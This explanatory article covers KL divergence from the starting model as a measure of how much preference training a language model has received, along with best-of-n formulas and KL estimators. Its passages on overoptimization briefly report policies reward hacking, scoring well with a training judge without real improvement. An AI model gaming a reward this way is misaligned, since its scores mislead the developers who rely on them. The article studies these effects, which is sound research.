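# KL divergence from the initial policy as a measure of preference-training strength

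## Preference training and the KL divergence from the starting model

In preference training, developers adjust a language model so that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate its responses more highly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, which is the model before this training, measures how far the training has moved the model. It compares the probabilities that the trained model gives to its own responses with the probabilities that the initial policy gives to the same responses. The divergence is zero at the start and usually grows during training. Many studies therefore treat it as a measure of how much preference training a model has received, and plot reward, quality or a particular behaviour against it.

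The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes it from two other kinds of training that developers apply after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer in a question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert says preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are easy for people to recognize but hard to specify.

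### A language model as a policy

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, which researchers write π(y|x) and call a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire response.

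The initial policy, π0, is the model from which preference training starts. Papers also call it the reference or base policy, and they differ in which model they use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from a version of GPT-3 already trained on human demonstrations. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had no such supervised stage. Their π0 had gone only through context distillation, which they liken to simple prompting. KL measures only the movement after π0, so the InstructGPT figure excludes whatever the model learned from demonstrations.

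### Comparisons, reward models and reinforcement learning

InstructGPT set the standard sequence of training steps. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good responses, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise judgements of which response is better, and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded a large set of comparisons.

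From such comparisons developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score r(x, y). Anthropic's papers call it a preference model. It is usually a language model whose last layer has given way to one that outputs a number. The link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response y1 to response y2:

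P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp r(x, y1) / [exp r(x, y1) + exp r(x, y2)] = 1 / (1 + exp[r(x, y2) − r(x, y1)])

Training adjusts the reward model until the observed judgements are as probable as possible under this formula. Equal scores mean an even chance of winning the comparison, a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so researchers fix the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

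The last step optimizes the policy against these scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The current policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. PPO compares the score with an estimate of the policy's expected score on that prompt, then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that did better and lowers it for those that did worse. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this limit is relative to a recent version of the policy, whereas KL(π‖π0) is measured relative to the policy at the start of the run. A run of many small updates can therefore end far from π0.

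Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model but doesn't train the policy further. The initial policy π0 writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. The extra computation happens when the model is used, since each returned response requires generating n. The procedure acts as a new policy that returns high-scoring responses more often than π0 would, and a simple formula in n gives its KL from π0. This makes best-of-n a common baseline for reinforcement learning.

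All of these methods use training or selection to maximize a proxy reward, a score that stands in for something else. In the sequence above, this score comes from the reward model, which is fallible. When Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward model on contractors whose judgements were not used to train it, it predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than the contractors agreed with one another.

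The gold reward is the score that an experimenter treats as the truth. Measuring it precisely with human judgements would take a great many of them, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as gold, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and measure the gold score at every stage. The gold model represents human preferences imperfectly, but the experiment defines its scores as correct, so the researchers can measure the gap between proxy and gold without collecting more human judgements. How far their results carry over to real people is a separate question.

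### The definition of KL

For a single prompt x, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial policy is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · [log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: draw a response from the trained policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is now than it was at the start, and average over many such draws. Researchers then average over prompts.

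KL is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. A response that training has made less probable can contribute a negative term, but the average over the trained policy's responses cannot fall below zero. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats. A response that has become e (about 2.72) times more probable contributes a log ratio of one nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

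Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The initial policy gives A with probability 0.90 and B with probability 0.10, and after training each has probability 0.50. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.50 · log(0.50/0.90) + 0.50 · log(0.50/0.10) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The second term accounts for almost all of the movement, because B has become five times more probable. Best-of-n would need n = 7 to produce a similar shift. If the reward model scores B above A, best-of-n returns B whenever at least one of the seven samples is B, which happens with probability 1 − 0.90⁷, or about 0.52.

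With the arguments swapped, the same two policies give a different number:

KL(π0‖π) = 0.90 · log(0.90/0.50) + 0.10 · log(0.10/0.50) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

The two directions use the same log ratios with opposite signs, but weight them differently. KL(π‖π0) averages over the trained policy's responses, so it is large when training has made formerly rare responses common, whereas KL(π0‖π) averages over the initial policy's responses, so it is large when training has made formerly common responses rare. If training removed A altogether, KL(π‖π0) would be log 10, or 2.30 nats, while KL(π0‖π) would be infinite. Because the two directions can give different values, KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although Lambert observes that people in the field routinely speak of "KL distance". When studies of preference training report KL, they nearly always mean KL(π‖π0).

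### The penalized objective and its exact solution

KL is also part of what many training runs optimize, a practice older than today's large language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong without it. A policy that maximizes expected reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response and writes that response every time. Better exploration would not prevent this collapse, and neither would a perfect reward model, because the objective attaches no value to variety. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty:

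maximize: expected reward under π − λ · KL(π‖π0)

The weight λ is the KL penalty coefficient. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues write it as λ in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), while Ouyang and colleagues and many others write it as β.

This objective has an exact solution for any λ above zero:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp[r(x, y)/λ] / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each response's probability under the initial policy, π0, by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and divides by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = λ · log(π*/π0) + λ · log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives −λ · KL(π‖π*) + λ · log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. Korbak and colleagues read the solution as an instance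 of Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and π* as the posterior. A response that π0 could never produce stays at zero probability however high its reward, so π* only redistributes probability among responses π0 could already produce.

In the two-response example, let A have reward 0 and B reward 1. The solution then depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL(π*‖π0) in nats |
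|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

A smaller λ permits a larger KL. Moving probability toward a better-scoring response raises expected reward, but it also raises KL as the policy moves away from π0. The move improves the objective as long as the gain in reward exceeds λ times the added KL. Lowering λ lets more moves meet this condition, so the best policy lies further from π0. Because λ is in units of reward, its effect depends on the reward model's scale. Doubling every score has the same effect on π* as halving λ, so two runs with the same λ and different reward models may have quite different optima.

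λ also doesn't determine how far a real run moves from the starting model, since training can stop long before it reaches the optimum. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and their KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference only from 50% to about 52.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be completely unnecessary.

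The exact solution also leads to another way of using preferences. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that if the reward equals λ · log(π*/π0) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, the prompt term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only differences count. The probability that a person prefers one response to another then depends on nothing but the two policies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) accordingly skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ and adjusts π to minimize the average of

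−log σ(λ · log[π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)] − λ · log[π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The DPO loss falls as the preferred response's probability, relative to its probability under π0, grows faster than the rejected response's. The loss includes λ but has no explicit KL term, and the algorithm doesn't sample from the policy during training. A researcher has to sample from the trained model to measure its KL divergence from π0.

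Researchers can thus measure KL(π‖π0) for PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling, even without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues set the penalty coefficient λ to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement learning experiments, and KL still rose steadily during training. Researchers have come to treat KL as a budget. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the field typically measures progress by the reward a method reaches at a fixed KL. These comparisons assume that a nat always represents the same amount of training, but Gao and colleagues doubted that this holds between different methods. If one model received more preference training than another, can researchers work out how much more from the two KL values?

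## Why researchers adopted KL as the measure of training strength

Researchers first used KL in language model training as a penalty to restrain reinforcement learning. Several years later, they began using it to measure how much training a model had received.

### From penalty to target

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. For the melodies, the researchers trained a network on existing music and kept a fixed copy as the prior policy, the counterpart of π0. They then used reinforcement learning to train another copy to follow rules of music theory, with in effect the same penalized objective that preference training uses today. The rules captured only part of what makes a melody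 good, so training on them alone could have overwritten what the network had learned from real music. The penalty guarded against this and also kept the melodies varied. Listeners rated the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. The paper used KL only as a term in the objective.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, extended the method to chatbots. They collected conversations between people and more than 40 dialogue models, then trained new models on this fixed data, rewarding signs of approval such as positive sentiment and longer conversations. A model trained this way can't test its responses on people, so it tends to overestimate the reward for responses that are rare in the data. Penalizing KL from a pretrained model kept the new models close to realistic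 responses.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined a KL penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons and applied both to GPT-2. They used the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In tasks where people judged only the style of a passage, they also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic.

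Ziegler and colleagues then ran into a problem of comparison. Runs with the same λ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, which made the resulting models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed a target for KL and let λ vary. A controller repeatedly compared the current KL with the target and adjusted λ:

e = (KL − target) / target, capped at ±0.2

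new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. With a target of 10 nats, a measured KL of 9 lowers λ by 1%, and 12 or more raises it by 2%. Researchers now measured KL and matched it between runs. Ziegler and colleagues also plotted reward against KL in a test that used an automatic sentiment score as the reward.

### From target to axis

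In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used KL to represent the strength of optimization, to find how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the reward model's scores stopped being useful. They trained policies with different values of λ, asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, and plotted the labelers' preferences against KL from the supervised model. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse. One policy reached a KL of 250 nats. Because summaries were limited to fewer than 48 tokens, this is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token in that policy's summaries was at least 180 times more probable under the policy than under the supervised model.

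In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues described KL from the supervised model as a "distance metric" and gave a formula for the KL of best-of-n, which let researchers plot PPO and best-of-n on the same KL axis.

Each PPO policy on the Stiennon plot was trained with a different λ. Bai and colleagues instead estimated KL throughout each run from the responses the policy generated, and plotted the square root of KL on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues used the same axis and wrote their formulas for gold reward in terms of d = √KL. For small changes to the policy, KL behaves like a squared distance, so its square root is the more natural scale, and reward rises roughly linearly with √KL.

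### KL as a penalty and KL as a measurement

By 2022, researchers were using KL both as a penalty term in the loss, which changes the training, and as a measurement, which they could take at any point in a run without affecting the training. Neither use requires the other. The penalty was negligible in Bai and colleagues' runs and absent from most of Gao and colleagues' runs, but both groups plotted their results against KL.

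When Gao and colleagues did vary λ, gold reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. The penalty acted much like stopping the run early, although they warned that this result could be sensitive to other training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides further evidence from an experiment in which a language model judged another model's responses and supplied the reward. The researchers used no penalty by default and also tried four values of λ from 0.001 to 0.1. At every setting, the policies showed similar reward hacking. They had learned to score well with the training judge without a matching improvement under a stronger judge that served as the gold standard.

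Much of the work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, has since dropped the penalty. Developers often train these models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The standard GRPO objective includes a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removes it. The paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model may move far from the initial model as it learns long reasoning, whereas RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it too far.

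DAPO also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and −1 for a wrong one. With this system, a 32-billion-parameter model went from nearly 0% to 50% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while plain GRPO reached 30%. The breakdown of this gain covers five other changes but not the removal of the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much the removal helped.

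Other papers give further reasons to omit the KL penalty. In RLHF, one reason to stay near the reference policy is that the reward model learns from responses collected under it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers. According to *Learning When to Think* (2026), the penalty would also discourage behaviours that the starting model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. Mistral gave two practical reasons in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models. The policy moved far from the reference model even with the penalty, and the resources needed to keep a copy of that model for computing KL were hard to justify. The resources needed are a weaker argument against measuring KL, because a researcher needs the copy only when taking a measurement.

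*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the KL penalty for models that take both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks, but it moved further from the reference model and did consistently worse on general benchmarks.

Reasoning research from 2025 and 2026 no longer always reports KL from the starting model. *DAPO* charts accuracy, response length and entropy, a measure of how random the policy's output is. *Magistral*, from Mistral, examines the path of the model's weights during training. KL remains central to research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models with GRPO and no KL penalty, then used KL from the starting model to predict how much the models had forgotten. Lambert considers this a powerful tool because it needs only data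 from the new task. However, the study's main measure is KL(π0‖π), the opposite direction from the usual one.

Some papers that do include a KL term measure it from a model other than the initial policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest one because the policy was expected to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes experiments that train models from scratch and penalize KL from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks KL in both directions between the policy and the best checkpoint of an earlier DAPO run. None of these values measures how far a model has moved from π0, so readers need to know which reference model a training report uses to interpret its KL curve.

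### The argument for KL as a dose

Researchers who plot results against KL use it to measure how much training a model received, much as pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its dose. Other measures are more obvious choices.

The number of training steps is the simplest measure of training strength, but the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and the batch size. It may also depend on the model. Gao and colleagues found that, after the same number of steps, a policy with 6 billion parameters had a smaller KL divergence from its initial policy than one with 1.2 billion.

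The penalty coefficient λ doesn't determine how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same λ but different random seeds moved the policy different distances. In a run without a penalty, λ stays at zero however far the policy moves.

Proxy reward is a stronger alternative to KL, since training maximizes it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward than against KL. But each reward model has its own scale, so proxy reward has no common unit across runs that use different reward models. It is also often the result that researchers want to explain.

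One attraction of KL is that it is zero before training, which gives every run a natural starting point. That point depends on the choice of π0, however, so 10 nats from InstructGPT's starting point leaves out more of the earlier training than 10 nats from Anthropic's. If developers replace the reference policy with the current model during a run, as they did for *DeepSeek-R1*, KL from the new reference drops to zero even though the model has kept everything it learned.

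KL also rises as training proceeds, roughly with the square of the number of steps in the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues. A KL penalty can prevent this rise. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used a controller to hold KL near a target while training continued. In their sentiment test, policies trained on 2 million continuations earned clearly less reward than the best possible policy at the same KL, and further training largely closed the gap. Two policies can therefore have the same KL after very different amounts of optimization. This is a strong objection to using KL to measure the amount of training in penalized runs, but a weaker one in unpenalized runs.

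KL is also attractive because it depends on what the model writes, not on how training produced it. Two runs that reach the same output distribution have the same KL, even if one takes many small steps and the other a few large ones, or if one adjusts every weight and the other only a small added set.

Changes inside the network appear to be a poor substitute for KL. Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing, trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL(π0‖π) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting and KL(π‖π0) for 93%, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of change in the weights and 52% to 55% for changes in the network's internal activations.

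KL still depends on how researchers measure it. It is an average over prompts, and training that transforms a model's answers to medical questions may barely change its answers about programming, so the two sets of prompts would give very different values. KL also depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the output is. Stiennon and colleagues had the policy sample at random during training, but for their final human evaluations they used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most probable next token. A KL value for the policy in training therefore doesn't exactly describe the summaries that people judged.

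Best-of-n shows another advantage of KL, because it has no training steps, learning rate or λ. The formula that Stiennon and colleagues gave is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which puts best-of-16 at 1.84 nats and best-of-1,000 at 5.91. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses the same formula in a comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning for image generators, but treats it as an upper bound. The true value can be much lower when a model often repeats itself. In the earlier example with only two possible responses, A and B, the formula gives 1.09 nats for n = 7, while the actual KL is 0.56.

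KL values from different methods also aren't necessarily comparable. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that when PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues later questioned comparing methods by KL because of the same pattern.

Finally, results from a single method tend to form smooth curves when researchers plot them against KL, and Gao and colleagues could fit simple formulas to theirs. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, because KL grows steadily with the number of steps in an unpenalized run, so a plot against steps would look smooth too. The evidence is stronger when runs with different settings fall on the same curve, as gold reward did for different values of λ. Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar pattern in their image experiment,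 where forgetting followed a single curve across supervised and reinforcement learning and across different sets of training labels.

The relationship is looser in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which also measured KL(π0‖π), found that a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting. It reports a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation.

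## Calculating and estimating the divergence

KL is an average over every response a model could write, and there are far too many to list. For best-of-n, a short derivation gives a formula for KL that depends only on n. No such formula exists for a trained model, so researchers estimate KL from a sample of its responses.

### The best-of-n formula

Suppose that π0 almost never writes the same response to a prompt twice, and that no two responses have the same reward. Each response then has a quantile u, the probability that a new response from π0 scores no higher. A response with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what π0 writes. For responses drawn from π0, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scale of the reward model.

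Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the largest quantile u. The largest u is below τ only if all n are, which happens with probability τⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the selected response's quantile, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The density under π0 is 1 everywhere, so best-of-n makes a response at quantile u n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as it was under π0. With n = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as probable and the median response about 2,000 times less probable.

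KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u)

The average of log u for the winner is the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹·log u from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. This gives the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so under these assumptions the value is the same for every reward model, prompt and response length.

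In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022), Hilton and Gao explain why log n is a natural first guess for the KL of best-of-n. Best-of-n is roughly equivalent to sampling from the top 1/n of π0's responses. Sampling only from that top 1/n would make each of those responses n times more probable, so the KL would be exactly log n. Best-of-n sometimes returns a response from outside the top 1/n, which lowers its KL by (n − 1)/n, or nearly one nat when n is large.

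| n | KL in nats | Win rate against π0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The win rate is the probability that the best-of-n response has a higher reward than a single response from π0. If we draw n + 1 responses and assign one to π0 and the rest to best-of-n, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). The same reward is used both to select the best-of-n response and to compare it with the one from π0, so a high win rate doesn't show that people would prefer it.

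Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats, so best-of-n reaches only small KL divergences in practice. Hilton and Gao report that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the same divergence.

### Why the formula is an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues and many others treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound.

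Their simplest case has two responses, each with probability 1/2 under π0, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, so it returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. With n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With n = 1,000, best-of-n almost always returns the better response. That response has only doubled in probability, so the true KL is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. Increasing n further barely changes the policy, but the formula's value grows without limit.

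A response with probability 1/2 covers half of the quantile scale. The derivation counts all of best-of-n's shift toward higher quantiles, including the shift within that half. It should not count the shift within that half, because every point there stands for the same text and the shift doesn't change what the model writes.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the bound from the data processing inequality, a general result that the KL between two distributions can't increase when both pass through the same mapping. Here the mapping turns quantiles into responses, and KL falls whenever the mapping merges quantiles that best-of-n treats differently. The formula is exact when each response has its own reward and the rewards have a continuous distribution with no gaps. Mroueh's proof also covers reward models that give several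 responses the same score, a case that the proof by Beirami and colleagues excludes.

How much this matters depends on how often π0 produces the same response more than once. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and δ = one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. Long, open-ended responses usually have very small probabilities, so the formula should work well for stories or essays. It is less accurate for questions with short answers. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the formula was clearly too high by about n = 20.

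KL can also rise in steps, which a smooth curve in log n can't reproduce. In another of their examples, π0 has five possible responses, and the best has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. KL levels off early because best-of-n soon selects the second-best response almost every time. It climbs again only when n nears 10,000 and the best response begins to appear among the samples.

Beirami and colleagues therefore proposed an estimator that also uses ε, the probability of the returned response under π0:

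(1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

When ε is much smaller than 1/n, the estimator reduces to the usual formula. When ε is much larger than 1/n, it approaches log(1/ε), the KL of a policy that always returns that one response. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the estimator averages 0.61 nats for n = 7, much closer to the true 0.56 than the 1.09 given by the usual formula. The researchers conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true KL. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests turned up no exception.

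Older plots that use the formula are still usable because the direction of the error is known. They may place best-of-n too far to the right, so its actual KL is at most the plotted value. The formula doesn't carry over unchanged to variants. Soft best-of-n, for example, picks among the n responses at random but favours those with higher scores. Its KL depends on the strength of that preference as well as on n, and Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derived separate bounds for it in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

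### Estimating KL from sampled responses

For a trained model, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take a prompt and let the trained policy π write a response.
2. Run the response through both π and π0, and record the log-probability that each model gives to every token.
3. Add up the log-probabilities for each model and subtract π0's total from π's. The result is the log ratio for this response.
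4. Repeat for many responses and prompts, and average.

The responses must be sampled from π, because KL(π‖π0) is an average over π's responses. The average of the log ratios is an unbiased estimate, meaning it is not systematically too high or too low.

An estimate from a single response can still be negative. In the two-response example, the log ratio is 1.61 if the sampled response is B and −0.59 if it is A. The trained policy writes A half the time, so half of all single-sample estimates are negative, although their average is the true 0.51 nats. The mean over a small batch can also be negative if the batch happens to contain far more A's than B's. These negative estimates are sampling noise, and they are most common when π is still close to π0.

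### Three estimators

The noise led researchers to look for alternatives to the plain log ratio. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three formulas, now known as k1, k2 and k3. All three use the ratio r = π0(y|x)/π(y|x) for a response y sampled from π. The table applies them to the two-response example, where r is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B and the true KL is 0.51 nats.

| Estimator | Formula | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Standard deviation |
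|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

k1 is the log ratio itself. It is unbiased but noisy, because positive and negative values have to cancel.

k2 squares the log ratio, so it is never negative. It is biased, here by 44%. The bias nearly vanishes when the two policies are close, because the average of k2 and the true KL then follow the same quadratic approximation.

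k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over responses sampled from π, r averages to 1, since the sum of π(y|x)·π0(y|x)/π(y|x) over all responses is just the sum of π0's probabilities. The added term is therefore zero on average and introduces no bias. It tends to be high when k1 is low, so it cancels part of the noise, a technique that statisticians call a control variate. k3 is also never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

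Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. When the means were 0.1 apart, the true KL was 0.005. The standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the means were 1 apart, the true KL was 0.5, and k2 and k3 lost most of their advantage over k1. The standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true KL, and k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

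That conclusion holds for policies that are close together, but preference training often moves them far apart. Suppose training cuts the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.001. The true KL is then 2.29 nats. A sample of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no A, in which case k1 gives 2.30 and k3 gives only 1.40. If A appears once, r for that response is 900, and the k3 average jumps to 10.3. k3 is still unbiased, but only because rare, very large values offset its underestimates in most samples.

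*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reports an example of this with a version of GPT-2 trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The experiment sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The average KL estimate was 6.76 nats for k1 and 6.28 for k3. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. k3 varied more because of occasional negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the trained model rarely wrote. The paper attributes k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r.

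Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two general problems with k3 in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. Its variance can be infinite when π is much narrower than π0, and it is biased when π gives zero probability to an output that π0 can produce. In one test with a narrow bell curve and a true KL of 1.13, they drew 10,000 samples four times. k1 came within 0.01 of the true value each time, while k3 ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

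k3 also depends on where the responses came from. To save time, large training systems often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3_kl_token_estimate*, a ready-made k3 function, the estimate is unbiased only for tokens that the measured policy itself sampled. For other tokens the average is still positive, but it estimates neither direction of KL. A researcher can correct for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older copy.

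The same three formulas are also used in training objectives, where different properties matter. Liu and colleagues showed that k1, though unbiased as a measurement, has no useful effect as a separate loss term. Once the responses are fixed, π0's log-probability is a constant, so it drops out when the loss is differentiated, and the remaining gradient averages to zero. In their experiments on mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this term behaved almost exactly like one trained with no KL term. k2 gives the correct gradient as a loss term, although it is the biased estimator of the three, and k3, which GRPO uses, gives only an approximation. A formula that works well as a penalty may therefore be a poor choice for the KL axis of a plot, and vice versa.

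### Splitting KL over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. KL splits in the same way, by what is called the chain rule:

KL(π‖π0) = average over responses from π of Σₜ KLₜ

Here KLₜ compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the tokens π has generated so far. The sum includes the end-of-response token, so a change in when the model stops also counts toward KL.

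KLₜ is much easier to compute than KL because it is a sum over only the vocabulary, perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, and each model already produces a probability for every token. Amini and colleagues used this to build a better estimator. They still sample responses from π, but at each position they replace the log ratio of the sampled token with the exact KLₜ over all possible tokens. This step, called Rao–Blackwellization, leaves the estimator's average unchanged and can't increase its variance. The estimate is also never negative, because every KLₜ is zero or positive.

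In the film-review experiment, the new estimator also gave 6.76 nats, and its standard deviation was 0.11 instead of 0.16 with one response per prompt, and 0.03 instead of 0.05 with ten. The first reduction roughly halves the variance, which is about what sampling twice as many responses would do. The remaining noise comes from the text before each position, which the method still samples.

The estimator adds little compute to that of running the models, but it requires both models' full next-token distributions, which take far more memory than one log-probability per token. Amini and colleagues found no earlier use of it in the literature or in the open-source RLHF libraries they checked. They also used it in the KL penalty, where it made training more stable and improved the trade-off between reward and KL.

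### How response length moves the axis

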